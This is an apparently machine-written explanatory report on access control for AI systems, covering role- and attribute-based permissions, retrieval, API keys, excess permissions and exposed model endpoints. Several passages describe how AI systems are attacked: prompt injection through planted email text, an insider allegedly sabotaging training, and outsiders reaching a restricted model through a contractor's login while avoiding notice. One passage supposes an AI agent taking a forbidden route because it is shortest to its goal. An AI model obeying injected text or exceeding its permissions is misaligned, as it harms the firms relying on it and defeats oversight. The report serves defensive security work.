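# Role-based access control, data hashing and network isolation for AI models and their data

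## What is being protected, and from whom

Access control is the branch of computer security that governs who may use a system and what each user may do with it. Organizations that build or use AI apply it to the models, the data those models read, and the network connections in and out. Some are ordinary companies that let a purchased model search their internal files. Others are laboratories that train models and want to keep thieves from copying them. Both use much the same techniques, most of which predate the models: permissions tied to job roles, codes that replace names, lists of software allowed to run, and networks with few or no outside connections.

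### One question to a company assistant

In a fictional example, a buyer at a manufacturing firm asks the firm's AI assistant what their steel supplier owes them for late delivery, and whether it can put the contract's renewal date in her calendar. Her question takes a path close to the one in Microsoft's technical guide to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs.

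An employee logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on her phone (multifactor authentication). The firm can add conditions, such as requiring her computer to meet its security rules. The software then checks whether her job allows her to use the assistant, and which of the programs connected to it she may use.

The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input. An indexing program has already split the firm's files into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The question goes through the same conversion, and a search picks the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's, returning only passages from files the buyer could open herself. The assistant adds these passages to her question and sends everything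 to the model, which writes an answer.

A model produces only text, so it cannot access the calendar itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software then carries out the request using a token, a string of characters that the calendar service accepts in place of the buyer's password. The reply appears on her screen, and Microsoft stores the prompt, the response and its citations as her interaction history.

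OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, a help page for business customers, describes a similar arrangement. Employees can retrieve only what the connected program would show them anyway, administrators can control access to programs by role, and installing the feature does not by itself give access to any data. In both designs, every refusal for lack of permission happens outside the model. The login service can deny the buyer access, the search can skip a file, and the calendar can reject the token. The model keeps no list of who may read what, and it continues whatever text it receives.

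### What there is to take

The most valuable asset in the chain is probably the model's weights, which the buyer's firm does not own. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, though a laboratory might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

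Training data is the vendor's concern as long as the firm uses the model without modifying it. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, can turn the firm's own contracts and personnel files into training data.

The firm is responsible for protecting the retrieval store from the first day. The store gathers passages from thousands of documents in one searchable place, and staff wrote many of those documents without knowing that a machine would index them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval systems, describes how data commonly leaks without malice when people put personal details into a file that is later indexed. Prompts and logs are easier to overlook. A log that holds the passages behind each answer is a second copy of the confidential files, and often a different set of people can read it.

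The ways into the system also need protection. The calling interface (API) is the address where programs send requests to the model, usually with a secret key. A thief with the key can run up the owner's bill and question the model about anything it can reach. The tools and their credentials, such as the calendar token, may be even more valuable, since a thief can use the token without going through the model. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the US research institute RAND, adds people to the list of things to protect because the access and decisions of privileged staff directly affect the security of everything else.

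### The guard at the door

The vocabulary of access control dates from the years when many people first shared one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A principal is any person, program or AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or a database) that requests access. Authentication is checking who the principal is, and authorization is deciding what it may do. The buyer's password and phone code authenticate her for the whole session, but the system authorizes each request separately. It lets her use the assistant and open the steel contract, but not the payroll file.

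The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, divides access control between a decision point, which uses the rules to decide whether to allow a request, and an enforcement point, which carries out that decision. In this report, an enforcement point is the component that every request must pass through and that can refuse it. A filter that checks only some requests does not qualify, and neither does a log, which records every request but cannot refuse any.

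Saltzer and Schroeder also gave a reason to deny access by default. When rules grant access, a mistake tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for years.

Their best-known principle is least privilege: each principal gets only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it to programs acting for users as well as to the users, and in the example it matters most for the programs. The indexing program reads every file it indexes, which may be nearly everything the firm has, so it is among the most powerful principals in the chain, although few people at the firm would think of it as a user. It needs to read files, but not to alter a contract or send anything to an outside address. In a survey of 602 organizations that had suffered data breaches, summarized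 in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), fewer than half were actively securing the identities of programs and agents.

Writing these permissions person by person is impractical for a staff of thousands. RAND's *Access Controls* describes the usual alternatives. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles such as "buyer", and people or programs get them by holding the role. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies a rule to properties of the principal, the object and the situation.

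### Three separate questions

The controls on an AI system answer three questions:

- Who may reach the model?
- Which data may reach the model, or its user?
- What may leave?

A firm needs to decide separately what a user may read and what an AI model working for that user may read. In January 2026, users of Microsoft's Copilot Chat found that the assistant was processing confidential emails that their firms' settings should have kept from it. Microsoft's defence, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, was that nobody saw anything they lacked the right to see. That may well be correct, but the model did not have permission to read those emails even though the user did.

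The same month, Politico reported that the acting director of CISA, the agency that defends US federal networks, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the summer before. CISA said the director had permission to use the tool for a short and limited period, according to a letter in which US Senator Grassley asked for an explanation. The documents were not classified, but they were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off security alerts, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. The director was allowed to use the model, but these documents should not have left the agency. On Politico's account, the agency's systems detected the uploads but did not block them in time.

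Many organizations have not yet asked what they need to protect, or from whom. About one in five in IBM's survey reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. A high figure was to be expected, since only 40% of all organizations surveyed reported using access controls on AI models and data. Attacked organizations still lacked controls more often than the full sample, as one would guess. This is weak evidence that missing controls lead to attacks, because the two figures may rest on differently worded questions and IBM sells such controls.

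### The adversaries

The people and programs that these controls have to stop differ mainly in how much of the machinery they get past.

Careless staff can expose data without trying to bypass any controls. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through non-company accounts. They upload source code to outside models more often than any other type of data. A private account bypasses the company login, permission check and log that the buyer's question went through, so the firm can act only on the device or at the edge of its network.

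Outsiders can defeat authentication with stolen credentials. A service that receives a valid token, for example, treats whoever presents it as the rightful holder. Verizon reports that credential abuse accounts for 13% of the known ways attackers get into a victim's systems, compared with 31% for the exploitation of software flaws. The 13% figure understates the problem for AI assistants, whose usefulness depends on holding tokens for other services. When attackers compromised Drift, a sales-chat product from the company Salesloft, they stole tokens that linked it to its customers' Salesforce records. One customer, the security firm Zscaler, suffered a data breach although, as Security Point Break (2026) reports, the attackers had not directly compromised Zscaler's own infrastructure.

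Insiders log in with their own valid credentials and are authorized to access much of what they want. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing document of a US research programme on hidden triggers in models, describes a Google employee whom the Justice Department charged with taking AI trade secrets to start a company in China, and an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by altering code. The second case rests on thin press reports, but if it is accurate, it is more worrying, because interns are supposed to have few permissions. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors and loyalties in models, lists ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by foreign intelligence as motives, and singles out executives for particular scrutiny. Stronger passwords don't stop any of these people, so the remaining defences are least privilege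 and records of who did what.

States can use all of these routes at once, for example by recruiting an insider and stealing a key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The security levels that laboratories use for model weights in effect rank defences by the strongest attacker they can stop. Fear of exposure restrains states somewhat, because an attack traced to a government damages its diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation, but companies cannot control that restraint. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter such theft and sabotage came first.

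Permission frameworks for AI agents came third on the same list. Some of the authors work for firms that sell related services, as the paper discloses. Gekker and colleagues count an agent that acts against the systems it runs on as one of the threats. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) likewise names both the people who misuse laboratories' internal models and the models themselves as sources of danger. "Adversary" is a loose word for such an agent, since it may go beyond its task without hostile intent, simply because a forbidden route was the shortest one to the goal. Its intent makes little difference to access control, because the agent already holds working credentials, can try many access points in a minute, and was let in by its owner on purpose.

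### Why AI strains ordinary access control

Access control developed around objects that a user either can or cannot open. A payroll file, for example, has a list of permitted readers, and the system checks that list before opening the file. A model's answer has no such list, because the model may have combined a dozen sources into one paragraph.

Data is hardest to protect once a model has been fine-tuned on it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical firm that fine-tunes a model on all its internal data, including personnel policies, and lets every employee use it. An employee outside the personnel department may then learn the contents of a restricted file from the model without opening the file, perhaps in paraphrase and perhaps without trying. Filters that look for names or card numbers will miss much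 of this, since a paraphrased pay policy contains neither. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product built on their remedy, but an older rule leads to the same difficulty. ADEPT, a system that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, labelled every output with the highest secrecy level among its inputs. Under that rule, every answer from a model trained on all the firm's files would carry the label of the most secret file, even if the answer contained nothing secret.

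Access is easier to control with retrieval, because the search can apply the buyer's permissions before the model receives any material. That works as long as the buyer is the only reader. If she asks the assistant to draft an email to the steel supplier, the supplier will read the result too, and nobody has checked the supplier's permissions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, concludes that verifying identity before retrieval is no longer enough, since permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has the material.

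The other strain comes from how an agent receives instructions. The supplier's email and the buyer's request both reach the model as text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. A sentence planted in an email can therefore work as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately, so that data could not be treated as a command. David C doubts that models will ever have such a complete fix.

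Security engineers have long called a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it a confused deputy. When an agent follows instructions in a stranger's email, its request to the calendar or the contract database still comes from the right principal with a valid token, so the enforcement point cannot detect that the email prompted it. Authentication still identifies the program making the request, but when that program is an agent, this is no longer enough to establish whose instructions it is following. David C advises developers to assume that the model can be fooled, to concentrate on using ordinary software around it to limit what it can do, and to consider not using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

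## Roles and permissions

The software gave the buyer access to her firm's assistant based on her job rather than her name. Business applications had controlled access this way since the 1970s, each with its own method, before Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) gave the idea a general definition in *Role-Based Access Controls*.

When Ferraiolo and Kuhn, both at NIST, proposed role-based access control, the US government's standard for secure computers recognized two types of access control. Under discretionary access control, a user who controls a file decides who else may open it. Under mandatory access control, the system compares a secrecy label on the file with the user's clearance. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought that neither suited most companies and civilian agencies. A nurse doesn't own the patient records she works with, so she shouldn't decide who else sees them. A hospital also needs to control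 who can write a prescription at least as much as who can read one, and secrecy labels do little to help with that. Under role-based access control, the hospital decides centrally what a doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist may do, and then records which of these roles each person has.

### Users, roles and sessions

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, split the idea into a base model with optional additions. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, merged the two lines of work, and the result became a US national standard in 2004. Its core has six parts:

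- Users are people.
- Roles are job functions, such as "trainer".
- A permission is a pair of an operation and an object, such as "read" and "speech dataset".
- The user assignment (UA) is a set of pairs that records which users hold which roles.
- The permission assignment (PA) is a set of pairs that records which roles carry which permissions.
- A session is a stretch of work in which one user has activated some or all of their roles.

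A user can hold many roles, and a role can have many users. Likewise, a role can include many permissions, and a permission can belong to many roles. Users get permissions only through roles, which is the main difference from the user groups in older operating systems. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a Unix administrator can easily list a group's members but has to search the whole file system to find out what the group may open. With a proper role, the members and the permissions are about equally easy to find.

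When a session s asks to perform operation op on object ob, the system grants the request if and only if

there is a role r in roles(s) such that ((op, ob), r) ∈ PA,

where roles(s), the set of active roles, can contain only roles that UA gives to that session's user.

Suppose Ana works at an AI company and has the roles of trainer and administrator, but logs in with only the trainer role active. If she tries to delete a dataset, which only administrators may do, the system blocks her. This protects her from her own mistakes, but it does not protect the company from deliberate misuse by her, because she could activate the administrator role and try again.

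Roles can also inherit permissions from other roles. If "lead trainer" is senior to "trainer", a lead trainer has every permission of a trainer plus some more, and the system grants a request when an active role or any role junior to it has the permission. Seniority is a partial order, so it passes down through any number of levels, and two different roles can't each be senior to the other. Inheritance saves repetition, but it also gives managers access to everything their staff can see. Sandhu and colleagues note that a team may have good reasons to keep unfinished work from its supervisor. They suggest giving the team a private role that no senior role inherits from.

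In the 1992 version of the test, Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote that a user can act *only if* an active role allows it, which leaves room for further conditions. For instance, a trainee supervisor can hold the supervisor role with some of its powers switched off. The 2001 version says "if and only if", so an active role that carries the permission is enough to allow the action. *Role Based Access Control*, a NIST question-and-answer list, says designers may still add conditions under the standard. They often need to, as the discussion of attributes below shows.

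### Separation of duty and two-party authorization

Some tasks, such as making a payment, are dangerous when one person has permission to do every step. Separation of duty is the rule that no single person may do so. If one person initiates a payment and another has to authorize it, fraud takes two people.

Static separation of duty limits which roles a user can be assigned. Ferraiolo and colleagues define it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. No user may be assigned n or more roles from the set. With the set {initiator, authorizer} and n = 2, an initiator cannot also be an authorizer. A firm with four purchasing roles could choose n = 3 so that one person can hold at most two of them.

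A small office may not have enough staff to give the two roles to different people. Dynamic separation of duty lets one person hold both roles but restricts their use. Definitions of that restriction differ. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted to let a person initiate some payments and authorize others, but never authorize a payment they had initiated. To enforce this, the system has to check who initiated each payment. The 2001 definition only limits how many roles from a given set a user can have active in one session. Read literally, it would let a clerk initiate a payment, drop the initiator role, activate the authorizer role and approve the same payment. A firm that buys a product with "dynamic separation of duty" should find out which version it is getting.

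Under two-party authorization, the system carries out an action only after two different people have approved it. Both may hold the same role. Anthropic, for example, requires two-party authorization for access to its model weights. Under separation of duty, by contrast, each person does their own step of a task alone.

RBAC alone cannot express a rule that requires a second person, because it tests one request from one session. Sandhu and colleagues left the control of sequences of operations outside the model's scope, though they saw roles as a foundation for it. In practice, a role can define who is entitled to approve, while separate workflow software collects the approvals and checks that they come from different people. That check depends on an accurate account list, since someone with two accounts can act as both parties.

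### Roles on an AI platform

*Role-Based Access Control for AI Data*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends that firms draw up a matrix of roles and types of data before configuring any software. The matrix below is for a fictional company that trains and serves its own models. An endpoint is a network address for sending requests to one version of a model. A dash means no permission.

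| Role | Datasets | Weights | Logs | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read, add, correct | – | Read data-processing logs | – |
| Trainer | Use in a training job | Create through a training job | Read training logs | – |
| Evaluator | Read test sets | – | Read test results | Call the test endpoint |
| Deployer | – | Release an approved version | Read service logs | Create, update, shut down |
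| Auditor | Read the catalogue | Read the version history | Read all logs | Read the settings |
| Application user | – | – | – | Call the public endpoint |

No role in the matrix can copy the weights. A trainer may start a job that writes them and a deployer may release them, but neither may open the file. This requires defining operations by what they accomplish rather than as "read" and "write". Ferraiolo and Kuhn illustrated this with a bank where a teller records deposits and a supervisor corrects errors. Both need to read and write the same fields of the same files, so file permissions can't separate the two roles. The bank has to grant "record a deposit" and "correct an entry" as separate operations, each with its own program.

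The company would probably want a separation constraint on the trainer, evaluator and deployer roles. With n = 2, nobody could train a model and also test it or release it. With n = 3, people on a small team could hold two of the roles, but no one could take a model from training to public release alone. RAND lists permission to start or modify training as a separate control, since anyone who has it can alter the model without touching the finished weights. The intern mentioned earlier, who allegedly sabotaged a training run, is an example of this risk.

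The matrix leaves out the most powerful role, the administrator who can edit it. An administrator who can change UA can assign themselves the trainer role. Sandhu and colleagues therefore separate administrative permissions from ordinary ones and suggest making the two kinds of roles mutually exclusive, so that security staff can grant access to the datasets but can't use it themselves. An administrator could still get around this with an accomplice or a second account.

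The software that enforces a well-drawn matrix can also be less precise than the matrix. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines, has RBAC built in. *KubeFence* (2025) points out that the Kubernetes rules cover which types of resource a user may create or change, but not the contents of the request. A trainer with permission to create a job may therefore be able to use every feature that jobs offer, including some the company never meant to allow. To enforce a permission such as "start an approved training job", the company needs another component that reads the contents of the request.

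### What roles save, and when they stop saving

Suppose the company has 500 employees who need 40 permissions each. If administrators grant permissions person by person, they make and maintain 500 × 40 = 20,000 grants. With 12 roles of 40 permissions each and one role per person, they need 500 user assignments and 12 × 40 = 480 permission assignments, or 980 in all. Roles also simplify changes. When an evaluator becomes a trainer, an administrator deletes one assignment and adds another, instead of comparing two lists of 40 permissions.

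The saving depends on the assumption that people come, go and change jobs quickly while the jobs themselves change slowly. That assumption seems to have held well enough for RBAC to spread. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC* cites a 2010 economic analysis which found that most users in organizations of 500 or more were already using RBAC.

A wrong permission in a role goes to everyone who holds that role. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes a case from December 2021, when Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accidentally added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service. AWS had meant the service to see only descriptions of the files. Customers don't control such policies, so they had made no edit that might have alerted them to the change.

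Roles work less well when access depends on more than the job. Suppose the company runs 8 projects and sorts its data into 4 classes, from public to highly restricted, and a trainer should see only her own project's data, up to her own class. If each combination needs a role, the 12 job functions become 12 × 8 × 4 = 384 roles. At 40 permissions each, that makes 15,360 permission assignments, plus at least 500 user assignments. The total of 15,860 is only about a fifth below the 20,000 direct grants that roles were supposed to replace, and each role has fewer than two employees on average.

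Security engineers call this role explosion. It tends to get worse with time because organizations create roles when they need them, occasionally add permissions, and almost never delete a role, as the identity-software maker Evolveum observes in *Role Explosion*. Deleting a role risks locking somebody out, while keeping it causes no harm that anyone notices.

Organizations can avoid this explosion. Schaad, Moffett and Jacob's *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* describes a bank that managed more than 50,000 employees with about 1,300 roles, roughly one for every 40 people. Software can also remove the need for separate roles for each project. *JANUS* (2026) explains that a Kubernetes administrator can define a role once for the whole cluster, then bind a user to it within a single namespace, a named partition of the cluster. If each project has its own namespace, one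 definition of "trainer" serves all eight projects, and the 384 roles shrink to 48. Administrators still have to keep the bindings correct, but they no longer maintain eight copies of each list of permissions.

### Attributes and relationships

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids this multiplication of roles. Ana is now a trainer on a project called Heron, with clearance for confidential data, and she asks to use a speech dataset. Under RBAC, she needs a role such as "trainer, Heron, confidential". Under ABAC, the company writes one rule: a trainer may use a dataset in a training job if the dataset belongs to one of her projects and its class is no higher than her clearance. If one such rule is enough for each job function, 12 rules replace the 384 roles. Rules can also include facts that change by the hour, which roles handle badly. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*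 (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) gives the example of a bank that admits tellers only between 7:30 am and 5 pm.

Attribute-based rules are harder to audit than roles. To find out what Ana can access under roles, an auditor looks up her roles and reads their permissions. Under rules, the auditor has to evaluate every applicable rule against every object, using Ana's current attributes and sometimes following the exact order in which the system applies the rules. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil note that n yes-or-no attributes allow up to 2^n combinations, and conclude that it can become impossible to work out how much risk a given job position carries. The attributes also need to be protected, because editing them can change access. If Ana's project comes from the personnel database, a clerk who edits that field changes what Ana can read, probably without knowing it.

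Relationship-based access control decides access from recorded links between particular people and things. The system stores facts such as "Ana is a member of Heron" and "the speech dataset belongs to Heron", and it grants Ana's request for the dataset because a chain of permitted links connects her to it. This suits cases where neither a job title nor a general property is enough to decide access. NIST's FAQ discusses a doctor who should see a patient's chart only if he is that patient's attending doctor. The system can handle this by recording a link between each patient and the doctor treating them, whereas creating a role for every pair of doctor and patient would be impractical.

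An auditor can trace a single decision fairly easily here, since the chain of links is the reason for it. The effects of a new link are harder to foresee. If members of a programme may read the data of its projects, and someone files Heron under a larger research programme, everyone in that programme can read the speech dataset, although nobody has edited its permissions. To find out who can access the dataset, the auditor has to follow every chain that ends there.

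RAND reports that OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, advises developers to prefer attributes and relationships to roles where appropriate. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil prefer to combine roles with attributes. In their role-centred version, the system grants only permissions that both the active roles and the rules allow, so rules can remove permissions but never add them. They consider access decisions that depend on ten yes-or-no attributes, four of which rarely change. With only roles or only rules, an organization might need 2^10 = 1,024 of them. If roles cover the four stable attributes and rules cover the other six, it needs at most 16 roles and 64 rules.

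This combination seems the best fit for the AI company because the rules can never give a trainer more access than the trainer role allows, so the auditor can still quickly find the upper limit of a trainer's access. But if the role covers all eight projects and only the rules narrow it, that limit is the whole company's data for every trainer, and the auditor has to evaluate the rules to learn anything more precise.

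### How permissions pile up

These models describe what access should be when it is first set up, but most problems come later, when people change jobs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn assumed that an administrator would delete the old role and grant the new one. The new role is urgent because the employee can't work without it, but nobody needs the old one deleted, and colleagues may still want help with the old work for a few weeks. An employee who moves from data engineer to trainer to evaluator over five years can end up with permission to choose the training data, train the model on it and record the test results. If someone had defined a static separation constraint, it would have blocked the assignment of the evaluator role.

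Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation of duty breaks down unless each account corresponds to exactly one person. If five evaluators share one login, the log shows that "evaluator" approved a model but not which person did, and the company can't remove one person's access without changing the password for the other four.

Service accounts, which programs use instead of people, often have the broadest permissions of all. The standard barely covers them because Ferraiolo and colleagues limited users to human beings for simplicity. On the AI platform, no person in the matrix can copy the weights, but the training program runs under an account that reads and writes them. If the company uses the same account for its data-processing and monitoring programs, a flaw in any of these exposes the weights. FINOS recommends giving each model, pipeline and script a separate identity with its own minimal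 role, and AI agents make this need more pressing. In the breach of the bank Capital One, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, a single compromised program exposed more than 700 storage locations because its permission covered every location instead of a named few.

### How much excess access there is

Yeboah-Duako and Datta also recently measured the permissions given to programs rather than people. They examined 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Their tool reads the source code, works out which permission each call to a cloud service needs, and compares these with the permissions the developers granted. In 47.7% of the applications, the developers had granted more permissions than the code needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. In 88.6% of cases, a single policy covered all of an application's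 programs, so each program could do whatever any of them needed to do.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta's most dramatic figure, that developers could remove 99.65% of all granted permissions, is less informative than it seems because just 184 applications account for about 98% of the total. These applications used wildcards, which grant every operation whose name fits a pattern. The tool also misses calls that pass through certain third-party libraries, so it underestimates the permissions applications need. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran several applications with the trimmed permissions, they found one that broke as a result, but deployment problems kept them from testing many others on AWS itself. Companies may also be more careful with their production systems than open-source developers are with their projects. Even so, busy developers plausibly grant nine permissions where one would be enough.

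The evidence on people comes from a larger dataset but is weaker. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Cyera, a data-security company, produced the study with Oso, which sells authorization software, and they interpret the 96% differently. Cyera describes it as the share of workers who take no action in most applications, while Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) presents it as the share of their access that workers leave unused. Cyera's finding that active users exercised 17% of their permissions is more informative. Some of the unused permissions are surely legitimate, since an engineer may go years without needing to restore a backup. But Oso counts a permission to read customer records as fully used once a worker has opened a single record, so the study misses the excess access of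 people who can see 50,000 records and need 20.

There is less data on AI systems specifically. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) finds that in 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services can take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. Tenable sells tools that look for such roles. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), 31% of organizations that had suffered a cloud-related breach named excessive permissions among the causes. It is hard to say how many of those breaches tighter permissions would have prevented rather than only limited.

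### Reviews and expiry dates

The traditional remedy is the access review. FINOS schedules one every quarter or half-year, in which managers or data owners go through a list of who has what access and confirm or revoke each entry. Reviews catch the former data engineer who still has her old role, but they are worse at catching a role that has gained permissions, partly because of a choice in the standard. Ferraiolo and colleagues required every RBAC product to list the users of a role and the roles of a user, but made it optional to list the permissions of a role or user because many accepted products couldn't do so. A manager may therefore confirm that Ana is a trainer without seeing what trainers can now do.

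A review also shows permissions at only one moment. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) tracked the permissions of service accounts and similar identities over time in a large organization's Microsoft cloud. Some identities moved through recurring sets of permissions, in patterns of escalation that an analysis of any single moment would miss. If an account gains a powerful role the week after one review and loses it the week before the next, neither review will show it.

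Time-limited grants make permissions expire by default instead of lasting until someone removes them. For example, Ana asks for access to the restricted dataset for eight hours, someone approves it, and the permission lapses unless she asks again. If permissions become unnecessary at random times and quarterly reviews catch all of them, each one still lasts about 45 days too long on average. An eight-hour grant can't outlast its purpose by more than eight hours. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default applies here too, since a user whose grant expires too early will complain. However, approvers who see twenty requests a day may stop reading them.

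Expiry also has to apply to work already in progress. When an administrator takes a role away from a user who is logged in, the standard lets the software end the session at once, switch off the role, or wait until the session ends. An office worker's session might last until the evening, but a training job can run for weeks. If the software only checks permissions when the job starts, the job keeps its access to the data and the weights until it finishes.

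## Controlling who can use a model

In the fictional AI company's role matrix, the application user's only permission is to call the public endpoint. Each request to that endpoint carries a secret string of characters. The server's software has to determine from that string alone who sent the request, which models they may use and how much.

### How an endpoint decides

Suppose the manufacturing firm from the first example writes its own program to summarize supplier contracts, and the program calls a vendor's model. A typical vendor's server makes five checks before it runs the model:

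1. The program sends an API key with every request. The server refuses if the key is missing, expired or revoked.
2. The server looks up which organization owns the key and which of its projects the key belongs to. With a key for the contracts project, the program can't reach a model that the personnel department fine-tuned in another project.
3. The key may have a scope, which is a list of permitted operations. It might allow sending prompts but not uploading files or creating more keys.
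4. The project has a list of models it may call (its entitlements). Vendors usually open most models to every paying customer and a few only to customers they have approved.
5. The server compares recent use with the limits on requests and spending.

For a key k, an operation op and a model m, the server runs the request only if

k is valid, op ∈ scope(k), m ∈ models(project(k)), and use(k) < limit(k).

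RAND advises giving each application its own token with only the privileges it needs. If someone steals the contract program's token, the firm can revoke it without stopping any other program.

A common way to limit the request rate is to give each key a stock of credits. Each request uses one credit, and the stock refills at a steady rate r up to a maximum B. In any period of length T, a key can be used for at most B + rT requests. With B = 100 and r = 10 per minute, the limit is 4,900 requests in eight hours. Vendors use such limits largely to share out computing capacity, but they also cap the number of requests a thief can make with a stolen key.

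For ordinary models, a vendor may have little more than a customer's email address and payment card details. For restricted models, it may also ask for an identity document, proof that a company exists or a description of the planned work. It normally checks these once, when someone applies, not on each request, so anyone who later obtains the customer's key gets the same access.

All these checks govern permission to query a model, which means sending it prompts and receiving answers. Permission to hold the weights is far more serious. The owner of an endpoint can log requests, filter answers, and quickly slow down or cut off a customer, but can do none of this once someone has a copy of the weights. A laboratory can therefore sensibly let millions of people query a model while letting almost nobody read its weights.

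### The Mythos incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company instead gave a small group of launch partners, including large technology firms, and around 40 other organizations access for defensive work under its Project Glasswing programme. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

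Anthropic has confirmed only part of this. In its first statement, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), it said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. A week later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) relayed Anthropic's report that it had revoked the access and had no other access concerns. The central claim therefore seems true, since Anthropic could only revoke access that existed.

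The details come from Bloomberg, which relied on a person familiar with the matter, screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg reported that the group met in a private online forum and that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used this member's credentials and worked out the model's network address, partly from the way Anthropic names its other models. SiliconANGLE adds that the group used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. The members reportedly used the model regularly but avoided cybersecurity tasks so as not to attract attention. Bloomberg's source also claimed that they could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later assurance. None of the reports suggests that anyone obtained the weights.

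Guessing the model's address should have been harmless, though much of the coverage focused on it. Keeping an address secret can't stop anyone who learns it. If the reports are right, the more important failure was that people could use a contractor's login to reach a model they had no permission to use. Either the vendor's environment did not check entitlements for each model, or it gave the contractor an entitlement and could not tell who was using it. An entitlement check that runs on every request is architecture, so Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, seems too sweeping when he tells SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". This incident suggests that such a check was missing or too loose.

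Delegation makes such failures likely even when each partner is careful. Anthropic can approve an organization, but the organization decides which of its staff and contractors get access. Suppose 50 organizations each admit 20 people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of lending or losing their access. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 people does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

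A model's owner can lower these odds by issuing credentials to named people instead of whole organizations, setting an end date for access, and keeping its own log of requests. These steps would slow partners down, which matters when the purpose is to let defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. They also would not stop a contractor who deliberately lets friends use an approved account, although the log might show one person apparently working from several places at once.

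### Endpoints with no lock

A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has to build its own checks, because the developer's logins and limits do not come with the file. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama, a popular program for running such models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on by default. Its local API requires no login, so if an operator opens it to the internet, any stranger can use the models and also load, copy or create them.

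Several companies have tried to count the AI endpoints exposed on the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported in September 2026 that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 of them. Only 2%, or roughly 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which makes the web server require credentials before it returns anything. Strangers could not necessarily use the other 98%, because an application can show its front page to everyone and still require a key to call the model. Mysterium sells private network connections, so it benefits when the internet looks dangerous. Earlier in the year it published a similar study of exposed configuration files, *Millions of Publicly Exposed .env Files Put Internet Services at Risk* (Mažonaitė, 2026).

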